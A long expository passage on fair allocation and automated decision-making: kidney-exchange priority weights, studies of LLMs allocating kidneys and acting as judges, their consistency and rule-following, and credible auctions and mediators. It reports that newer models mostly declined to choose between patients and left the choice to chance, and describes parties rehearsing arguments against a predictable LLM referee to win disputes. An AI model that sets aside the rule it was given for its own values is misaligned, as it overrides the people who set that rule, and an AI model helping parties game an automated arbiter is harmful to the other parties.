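The survey had no question about whether saving two patients of one kind was better than saving three of another, so Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm solves the clearing problem twice. It first gives every transplant a weight of 1 and records the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then uses the survey weights but accepts only solutions with at least *Q* transplants. If Bea is 30, Ben is 70, and both are light drinkers without cancer, Bea now gets the kidney every time.

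The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the weights. Both versions found matches for about 62% of pairs. That share was about the same for every profile without the weights, but with them, patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. The three highest-scoring profiles gained substantially, and the three lowest lost.

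Almost all the gains and losses fell on underdemanded pairs, in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. These pairs are hard to match because few donors suit a type O patient and few patients can use a type AB kidney. Both versions matched the other pairs at about the same high rate. For a type O patient whose options were already poor, the tie-breaking rule could largely decide whether a transplant happened. Freedman and colleagues do not say whether this counts for or against using such weights.

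The evenly spaced weights gave nearly the same results as the survey weights. When two solutions differ by one patient, as with Ben and Bea, any two sets of weights with the same order produce the same choice. The exact weights can matter when solutions differ by more than one patient. With the survey weights, saving the top and bottom profiles together (1.003) beats saving the second and third (0.339), but with the evenly spaced weights it narrowly loses (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases were apparently too rare to affect the totals much. A committee that uses weights only to break ties can therefore focus more on the order of priority than on the exact weights. This would not hold for a points system like the US pilot's, where a large enough bonus can outweigh a transplant.

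### When people disagree

A single set of weights turns a narrow majority into a fixed rule. The survey weights imply that about 60% of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when neither has cancer. The algorithm always chooses the younger patient when the two are tied.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to let minority views influence the allocation. Using the same survey answers, she estimated how the importance people give to age, drinking and cancer varies across the population. Each time a pair enters the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws one set of priorities from this distribution and uses it to weight every transplant that the pair's donor could provide. The priorities represent those of a random member of the public, not the donor's own. As a result, a 70-year-old can sometimes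 be chosen over a 30-year-old in a tie.

Freedman scored each transplant by the rank of the recipient's profile in the priorities drawn for it, from 1 (most favoured) to 8 (least favoured). The median of the average ranks was 3.24 with the varied priorities, 3.66 with the single set of weights and 4.06 with no weights, and all three versions again found matches for about 62% of patients. The improvement is weak evidence that the method serves people better, because the score uses the same sampled priorities that the algorithm was trying to satisfy. The method also has a drawback for patients, since two identical ties can now be broken differently depending on whose priorities were drawn.

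More recent research suggests that people disagree about how and why a factor should count, as well as how much weight it should get. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. On two comparisons that everyone saw, the interviewees split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. Most thought that a patient's dependants should count, but some treated them as a yes-or-no question and others cared only about young children. Some valued time on the waiting list because it showed how long a patient had suffered, some because it showed urgency, and some because they thought a queue was fair. A survey that records only the final choice would miss these differences, which matter when a new kind of case comes up.

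People also judge the same case differently at different times. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who judged pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved several trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others seemed merely inconsistent. An allocator should presumably follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices doesn't show why someone's answer changed.

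Averaging may still do less damage in ordinary cases than the interviews suggest. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared models fitted to each person with models fitted to everyone at once. The individual models usually predicted choices better, but by less than two percentage points. Most of the comparisons were random, so many were probably easy. Ties in a real exchange can involve patients whose claims are much closer.

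### Who should be asked, and what they may decide

Freedman and colleagues agree with the most obvious objection to the survey, that people on Mechanical Turk have no special right to decide who gets a kidney. They describe the work as a proof of concept, advise against using their weights, and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also doubt that experts should decide alone, since medical training is little help in judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.

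An official US exercise in 2022 shows how hard it is to get the right people to take part. It concerned kidneys from deceased donors, which a national system allocates by its own rules. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared attributes such as medical urgency, waiting time and expected survival after transplant. About 65% of them worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% were from the general public or other groups. The groups weighted the attributes differently, so Larkin also reported results that counted each group equally. This correction is sensible, but it is also a value choice, because somebody has to define the groups and decide that hospital laboratory staff, as a group, should count as much as patients.

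According to a January 2025 update from UNOS, the committees used feedback from the exercise to set initial weights, and later worked with researchers at MIT to refine them. Larkin had warned that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey", and the committee still had to weigh the answers against its legal duties.

An allocator's priorities could well depend on who helps set them. *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* argues that when ethical principles conflict, the people affected are best placed to say which should come first, yet clinicians largely control who becomes a candidate. Patients tend to favour waiting time, urgency and quality of life, according to *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making*, and these priorities can conflict with getting the most benefit from each kidney.

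Even a perfectly representative survey could produce an unjust rule, because a majority may favour a criterion that wrongs the people it counts against. Freedman and colleagues reply that people choose the criteria in a separate step before anyone estimates weights. Most participants didn't consider race an acceptable criterion, so it never appeared in the profiles and the algorithm could not learn to use it. Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler bias may remain. Several of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees worried about such bias, pointing out that obesity can reflect poverty and that a criminal record can reflect bias in the justice system.

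*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a public survey about livers in which 76.5% of respondents would give priority to patients with lower predicted alcohol use, but only 24.7% would use predicted criminality. People seem to accept behaviour as a criterion when it affects how well the transplant will work. The survey could not show whether they also wanted to hold drinkers responsible for their illness. This matters for someone who has stopped drinking and has a good prognosis, because only blame would still count against them. A weight for "heavy drinker" combines prognosis and blame, so a committee that thinks blame has no place in medicine should use predicted medical benefit instead.

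### Letting an LLM choose

An LLM could in principle read a patient's whole file and assign a priority without any survey. Its developers' training would then determine the values it applied, and two recent studies suggest that those values differ from the public's and vary between models.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several LLMs the same 28 comparisons that Freedman and colleagues had used. The models agreed with people on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked profiles, but ranked those in between differently. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. In a tie between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, switching from either DeepSeek model to Llama would change who got the kidney.

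The models' choices were also far more uniform than people's. In another set of 14 comparisons, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When flipping a coin was also an option, people often chose it, but the models rarely did.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later experiment by much of the same team, seems at first to contradict this. It tested 12 newer models, some with extended reasoning, on a choice between a patient with healthy habits and one who used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient with healthy habits. Models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%, because most of them chose to leave the decision to chance.

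In a related set of cases, the models rated patients almost exactly as responsible for their habits as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they rated allocating on that basis as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the new cases, in which the two patients were identical apart from the behaviour. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" made no difference. The models had also changed between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference in results.

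There is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets an organ, as Hosseini and colleagues stress, and many doctors and philosophers would agree with the LLMs' choices, so this is not simply a failure of the newer models. An exchange that adopted such a model would still raise a problem of authority, because it would replace the public's rule with a different one that no committee had debated. It also could not assume that the next model would apply the same rule, since Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with healthy habits.

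Patients are wary of handing such decisions to AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, cites UK studies in which transplant recipients were open to AI but wanted clinicians to remain responsible for high-stakes decisions. In the US interviews, 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

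An operator can train an LLM to follow people's choices more closely. Dickerson and colleagues did this with 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and their best model's accuracy in predicting new decisions rose from 58% to 77%. The model also learned to express indecision, but over 60% of its undecided answers came in cases where people had made up their minds. A decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) fitted to the same data predicted 78% correctly. When the relevant facts fit on a short list, an exchange gains little by using an LLM to rank patients, and a small enough flowchart has the advantage that patients can read it.

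## Predictability and the choice between rules and discretion

A patient who can read a kidney exchange's flowchart can work out the result in advance. When a repair website uses an LLM to settle disputes, a driver can read the website's terms but can't be sure the LLM will apply them as written. How much the driver can rely on the LLM to do so depends on four properties, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them "consistency".

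### Four senses of predictability

An LLM has repeat consistency if it gives the same verdict every time it reads the same file. LLMs often lack it because they normally choose each word partly at random. Operators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, some variation remains, probably because of tiny rounding differences in how busy servers process requests.

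Wording consistency means the verdict stays the same when someone rephrases the file or the instructions without changing any fact. Who pays £500 shouldn't depend on whether the driver writes that the garage "never rang" or that "there was no phone call".

Model agreement is the share of cases on which two models, or two versions of one model, reach the same verdict. It matters because the website may replace its LLM between the booking and the ruling. Fixing the version in advance prevents this if the website keeps to it.

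Rule adherence is the share of cases in which the verdict is what the announced rule requires. The other three measures, repeat consistency, wording consistency and model agreement, only compare verdicts with other verdicts, so an LLM could score perfectly on them and still get every case wrong.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on three points in each of ten contracts, with twelve responses per point. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right all twelve times on 21 of the 30 points. In some cases, a model gave the same wrong answer every time, and a test that measured only agreement would have counted those answers as successes.

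A garage that has argued fifty disputes before a consistently wrong LLM can still predict its rulings, but a driver who has read only the terms cannot. High rule adherence puts the two on a more equal footing, because both can read the terms.

### A car accident in two states

Posner and Saran (2026) measured something close to rule adherence in *Judge AI* and again in *Silicon Formalism*. They gave LLMs two cases that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

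*Silicon Formalism* repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022) that compares a rule with a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance which facts decide a case. A standard, such as an order to drive at a reasonable speed, sets an aim and leaves the decider to weigh the facts. In the website's terms, the test of whether the customer approved the extra work is close to a rule, while the test of whether the work was "necessary" is a standard.

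In the invented case, a woman suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
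- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

This gives eight versions. Each of 61 judges received both sides' arguments and the legal sources, and had 50 minutes to decide one version. GPT-5 received the same materials and decided each version 25 times. It gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

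| Court | Correct result | Judges who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap applies | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap applies | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 16 of 25 |

The judges were right in 10 of 13 cases under the rule and 22 of 48 under the standard. This gap may not show that rules constrain judges more, because the two states' doctrines differ in content as well as form, a confound that both pairs of researchers admit. Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota applies the law of the shared home state. If judges find the place of the accident the more natural test, they would comply more often in Wyoming even if both doctrines were rules. In South Dakota, 26 of the 48 judges did apply the law of the accident state. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reported "stronger evidence"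 that rules constrain more, but the published version found weak evidence at best. Spamann and Klerman (2023) write in a summary that decisions were "less predictable than we expected" even under seemingly clear rules.

The 52% figure may also be unfair to the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, because it lets a court weigh other connections to a state. The Wyoming cases are therefore the fairer comparison. In those, 10 of 13 judges were correct and GPT-5 was correct 100 times out of 100, though 13 judges is a very small sample.

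Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 is a clear case of consistent error. It applied the law of the shared home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Asking it the same question again would not have revealed the problem.

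### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* repeats an experiment from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 US federal judges heard an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a military commander, had been convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. His lawyers argued that the prosecution should have had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

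The researchers varied the precedent (an earlier decision of the tribunal) and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent holding that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one holding that it was necessary, which favoured overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

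The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character, so a lawyer who used those reasons to predict the next decision would have expected precedent to matter and overlooked the defendant's character.

Thirty-one judges is a small sample, but a larger experiment had similar results. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports on 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect on their decisions, probably smaller than that of irrelevant facts about the defendant. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), by contrast, 91 students at elite US law schools who were given the original case followed the precedent and were not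 swayed by sympathy.

GPT-4o decided much as the students did. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times, using summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for the model. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured upholding it, and about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured overturning it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured upholding his conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so only 40% of the time.

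It still overstates the result to say that GPT-4o followed precedent, since it upheld roughly three-quarters of convictions even when the precedent favored reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding, because most real appeals fail. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could depart from one without breaking a rule. For both reasons, the car accident case is the better test of whether a judge follows rules.

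Posner and Saran then repeated the war-crimes case with other models and temperature settings. In 12 of 14 replications, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But of the eight that used the full documents, four showed some effect of the defendant's character, and in one of those four the effect was reversed. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues that would have swayed GPT-4o. This seems inconsistent with their own description of the materials, which places those cues in the statement of facts and the two sides' briefs, all of which GPT-4o read in full.

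### Asking the same question again

Posner and Saran also reran their 100 GPT-4o decisions later with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to fix the model's random choices. The overall pattern held, but 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. The stable pattern is therefore less useful to a party, who gets only one verdict, than to a researcher.

Cases that divide human judges produce even more instability. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals on which the judges had split and put each to three models 20 times at temperature zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. Any two of the three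 main models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers.

A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them, only different weightings of the arguments. That partly excuses the inconsistency, but human judges are not allowed to leave hard cases to chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention that Virginia's supreme court permanently removed a judge who had decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

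In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two chatbot answers on each of 29 tasks, with 50 trials per task. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts matched its own majority verdict on the task. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%). On a subset of ten tasks, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. These were small models grading well-matched chatbot answers, not legal cases. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between trials, so some of the apparent randomness may be order bias.

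A newer model can be less consistent than its predecessor. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four models as judges, running each comparison ten times with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one standard benchmark, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell to 3.6% for the next version, Sonnet 4.6. But when the two Sonnet versions scored each answer separately, the newer one was more likely to change which of two answers it rated better from one run to the next (14.7% against 12.2%).

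Other results fall in the same range. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement across five runs at temperature zero, and that some small models were more consistent than GPT-4o. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a spot check in which an LLM judge called Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items. Specialised decision models, which return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer, seem to be more consistent. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five such models made identical choices when given the same 50 items twice, and the fifth changed 4% of its choices.

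Rule adherence has clearly improved in the strongest models, while repeat consistency depends more on the particular model than on its age. GPT-5's perfect record is compatible with the instability on split appeals, because the car accident case was designed to have a correct answer, whereas the split appeals had divided the judges who heard them. Most of the instability comes from close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied on only 12.5% of Ayyagari's comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

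The usual remedy is to run the LLM several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose it rules for the driver with probability 0.7 on each reading. Two drivers with identical files then get different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the website takes the majority of 11 readings, this falls to about 14%. If the LLM rules for the driver with probability 0.9, the chance of different verdicts falls from 18% to almost zero. At 0.5, the chance stays at 50% however many readings the website takes.

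Voting also doesn't help with an LLM like GPT-4.1, which made the same error every time. In close cases, a split among the readings or a flip between reading orders can at least serve as a warning. A decision model's own probability may serve the same purpose. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the model Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts on one test over five passes, all on items to which it had given a probability close to one half.

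### Should a judge ever depart from the rule?

So far, high rule adherence has counted as a virtue. Formalists would agree, because they think a judge should decide by the legal materials alone. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to morality, policy and the facts of people's lives, and many of them think judges should. On this view, a judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice corrects the rule's mistakes and helps keep the public's trust, so GPT-5's perfect score is a cause for concern.

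In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran lean toward this view. They argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and nobody thinks students make better judges. I think this inference is too quick, because students may be better at ignoring a defendant's charm and worse at the rest of the job.

The war-crimes judges were not correcting an unjust rule when they treated a remorseful man more leniently than an unrepentant one for the same conduct.

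The car accident case gives realists better evidence. Judges reached the correct result in 23 of 33 cases when that result gave the injured woman full compensation, but in only 9 of 28 when it capped her damages. Posner and Saran caution that the pattern isn't statistically significant. Many people would share the judges' apparent dislike of the cap. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the experiment.

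Some of the departures were also plain mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the wrong state's law, 14 looked at where the parties lived by the time of the trial instead of at the time of the accident. The mistake may sometimes have been convenient, since 9 of 23 judges made it when it helped the victim and 5 of 25 made it when it hurt her.

The main reply to the realists is that people plan around announced rules. An insurer sets its premiums with the cap in mind, and a driver agrees to a repair because the terms limit the bill. A judge who avoids the cap out of concern for the victim also takes money from someone else, in this case the defendant, who would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself. A judge who quietly picks Nebraska law also leaves the cap in place for the next victim, whereas a supreme court that strikes down a cap does so publicly and for everyone.

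Rules also make departures easier to see. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap openly invoked a public policy exception. In South Dakota, 17 judges avoided the cap and none mentioned it in their reasons. Two judges are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that a judge has to explain a departure from a clear rule and can more easily hide a departure from a standard.

Departures from rules can also make outcomes worse. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model that predicted risk from the same information could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. But Posner and Saran point out that few important disputes depend on a single measurable quantity.

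### An emergency that the terms did not foresee

Suppose a garage is working on a car's brakes when it finds petrol dripping from the fuel line. There are flats above the workshop, and the driver is on a long flight and can't be reached. The garage repairs the leak for £150. The driver refuses to pay, because the website's terms allow extra charges only for necessary work that the customer approved. Whoever wrote the terms wanted to prevent padded bills and wasn't thinking about fires.

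A formalist referee would rule that the driver owes nothing. A realist would make the driver pay, because almost any driver would have approved the work and a garage shouldn't lose money for preventing a fire.

The argument from planning is weak in this dispute, since the driver didn't choose the website hoping for free emergency repairs. It is much stronger for later disputes, because garages may claim emergencies more often once they learn that emergencies excuse them from asking. The website could therefore make the driver pay this time and publish an exception for future cases, such as allowing up to £200 of urgent safety work after two unanswered calls. This respects the purpose of the terms and gives later parties a rule to plan around. The LLM must also detect that the terms don't fit the case and refer the case to someone with authority to amend them.

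Neither experiment tested this, because both supplied law that covered the case. The nearest evidence comes from further tests in *Judge AI*. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their party and then face trial for murder. Five fictional judges give conflicting opinions, each based on a different philosophy of law. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "realist", it used policy arguments to defend the result that the precedent already supported.

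Another instruction told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. The model still showed no significant sympathy effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. If a website told a similar model to "use common sense in emergencies", the model might follow the rules less closely without handling emergencies any better. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond better, so the website would have to test its own LLM on invented emergencies first.

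### Exploiting a foreseeable decision

Predictability helps dishonest parties as well as honest ones. Once the website publishes its £200 exception, a dishonest garage can call twice at three in the morning, get no answer, and then claim to have found £195 of urgent work. A standard such as "reasonable emergency work" is harder to exploit because the garage can't tell how much it allows, but this also leaves an honest garage unsure what it may do about a real leak.

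An LLM can be more predictable than any human judge because a party can test its arguments on the same model beforehand. A garage with access to the model can run the dispute in private and rewrite its statement until it wins. The more consistent the model is, the more reliably these trials predict the actual ruling. Traders can exploit an automated market maker in a similar way when they know its pricing formula.

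Making the LLM less consistent would not solve the problem, because anyone who can try again would benefit from the randomness. A garage with a 30% chance of winning on each reading has about a 66% chance of winning at least once in three attempts. The website would have to prevent repeat claims, and even then, honest parties could not predict their results.

Basing the rule on facts that are hard to fake is more promising. The exception could require two calls to the driver during working hours, at least an hour apart, and accept only the phone company's records as proof. It could also require a photo of the leak with the car's number plate in view, though a photo is easier to forge than a phone record. A garage could still predict how the LLM would treat the calls, but the easiest way to meet that condition would be to make them.

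## Commitment when the operator could break its own rules

A published rule helps the parties only if the operator follows it. In many mechanisms, the operator could profit by breaking the rule without any party noticing. The problem is clearest in auctions, because the profit is money.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one private bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the bids for a painting are £100 and £60, so the winner owes £60. If the auctioneer tells the winner that the other bid was £95, the auctioneer gains £35. The winner cannot detect the lie, because they would also owe £95 if the other bid really were £95. The loser cannot detect it either, because they know only that someone else won.

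The lie also removes the format's main attraction, that it is strategy-proof. Under the rules, a bid decides whether a bidder wins but not what the winner pays, so nobody can do better than to bid what the painting is worth to them. Once bidders suspect that the auctioneer charges close to the top bid, they start to bid less, because a higher bid would raise the price they pay if they win.

Some auctioneers have broken their own rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was considerably higher than the next bid. The paper also cites a trade newsletter's report that online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after bids came in.

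### Credible mechanisms and the auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest auctioneer could have produced the same messages and result if the other bidders had valued the item differently. The auctioneer can safely charge £95 for the painting but not £105, because the second-highest bid cannot exceed the winner's £100. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the operator a higher expected payoff than following the rules.

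Whether the auctioneer can cheat safely depends on what the bidders can compare. If the two bidders talk after the sale, they can tell that the £95 price broke the rules. Akbarpour and Li prove that when bidders share more information, the auctioneer never gains new ways to cheat safely and may lose some.

They note that the "auctioneer" could equally be a school choice authority. A family that is refused a place usually learns only its own result. If an official gave the last place to a friend's child, the authority could tell the family that applicants with higher priority had filled the school.

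Their trilemma is that, in the sale of a single item, no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue is at once static, strategy-proof and credible. An auction is static if each bidder acts only once, without knowing what the others have done. The result assumes that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. The distribution must be regular, which means that *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*) rises with *v*, where *F*(*v*) is the probability that a bidder's value is at most *v* and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*.

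Any two of the properties can hold together, and each pair identifies one familiar format, apart from some technical exceptions. All three formats use a minimum price, called a reserve.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. The auctioneer sees every bid but cannot profit from this knowledge, because the winner would notice being charged more than they bid, and selling to anyone else would bring in less. The drawback is that bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

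In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Bidders don't have to guess, because they can stay in until the price reaches their value. The auctioneer can invent a rival to push the price up, but doesn't know how high the real bidder will go. Suppose a painting is worth nothing to the auctioneer, bidders' values are spread evenly between £0 and £100, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at £60. The remaining bidder's value could be anywhere from £60 to £100. Selling now brings in £60, which is more than the auctioneer would make on average by using fake bids. Pushing the price to £70 succeeds three times in four, for an average of £52.50, and pushing it to £95 succeeds one time in eight, for an average of about £12.

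This protection holds only if the auctioneer has set the most profitable reserve, which is £50 in this example. With no reserve, if the rival dropped out at £20, the auctioneer could raise its average takings from £20 to about £31 by placing fake bids up to £50. Akbarpour and Li therefore stress that the ascending auction is credible because it is optimal.

### What a committed mediator makes possible

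Commitment can also let parties reach an outcome they could not reach alone. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2.

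The next version of the game adds a mediator, which Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define as a reliable entity that can play on behalf of anyone who asks, in a way specified beforehand, but cannot force anyone to use it. This mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and that it will defect for the delegating player if only one does. The table gives one player's payoff.

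| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. If both delegate, a player who switches to defecting drops from 2 to 1, because the mediator then defects for the other. Both delegating is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Both defecting remains an equilibrium, since delegating against a defector also gives a player 1.

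All this depends on the mediator keeping to its plan. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *q* that the other side has bribed the mediator's operator to defect on the other side's behalf while cooperating on the player's. If both sides delegate to the mediator, the player's expected payoff is 2(1 − *q*). Defecting guarantees a payoff of 1, so the player does better to defect once *q* exceeds one half.

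Tewolde and colleagues tested mediation on six LLMs in four dilemmas of this kind, telling each model to maximise its own points. Without a mediator, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the models could propose mediators, vote for one and delegate to it, they achieved about 70% of the possible gain from cooperation on average. In a simulation where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, the figure rose to 100%. The tests assumed a mediator that was certain to keep its word, so an operator would still have to find a way to provide that certainty.

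Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) make the same assumption in *Position*, which argues that mediators should shape how companies design their AI agents. In one example, two companies each choose a format for their agents to negotiate in. If both choose ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first company a bonus of 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second does not. Ordinary language is now better for the first company whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too. The mediator never has to pay the bonus, but only because both companies believe the promise.

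### Sealing bids with cryptography

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A commitment scheme works like a sealed envelope. The sender puts a bid and a long random number into a public function, which returns a code. The scheme is hiding if the code reveals nothing about the bid, and binding if the sender cannot find a different bid that produces the same code. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, add such a scheme to the second-price auction:

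1. Each bidder computes a code from their bid and a random number, and sends the auctioneer only the code.
2. The auctioneer forwards all the codes to every bidder.
3. Each bidder sends the auctioneer the bid and the random number.
4. The auctioneer forwards these to every bidder, and anyone can recompute the codes to check them.

In the sale of the painting, the auctioneer learns about the £100 bid only in step 3. By then it is too late to invent a £95 bid, because every bidder already has the list of codes and no code on it matches £95.

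The auctioneer could prepare for this by adding codes for fake bids of £75, £85, £95 and £105 in step 2. After seeing the £100 bid, the auctioneer opens the three lower fakes and says that the fourth bidder has disappeared. The winner then pays £95. Cancelling the sale whenever a bid stays sealed would prevent this, but it would also let anyone stop an auction by sending a code and never opening the bid.

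Ferreira and Weinberg instead fine anyone who does not open their bid, and give the money to the winner. In this example, a fine of more than £35 would make the trick unprofitable. In general, the fine needed depends on how bidders' values are distributed. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a large enough fine exists if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means very high values are rare. For a broader class of distributions, a fine can make the gain from cheating as small as one likes. For some regular distributions, no fine is enough, even with a single bidder.

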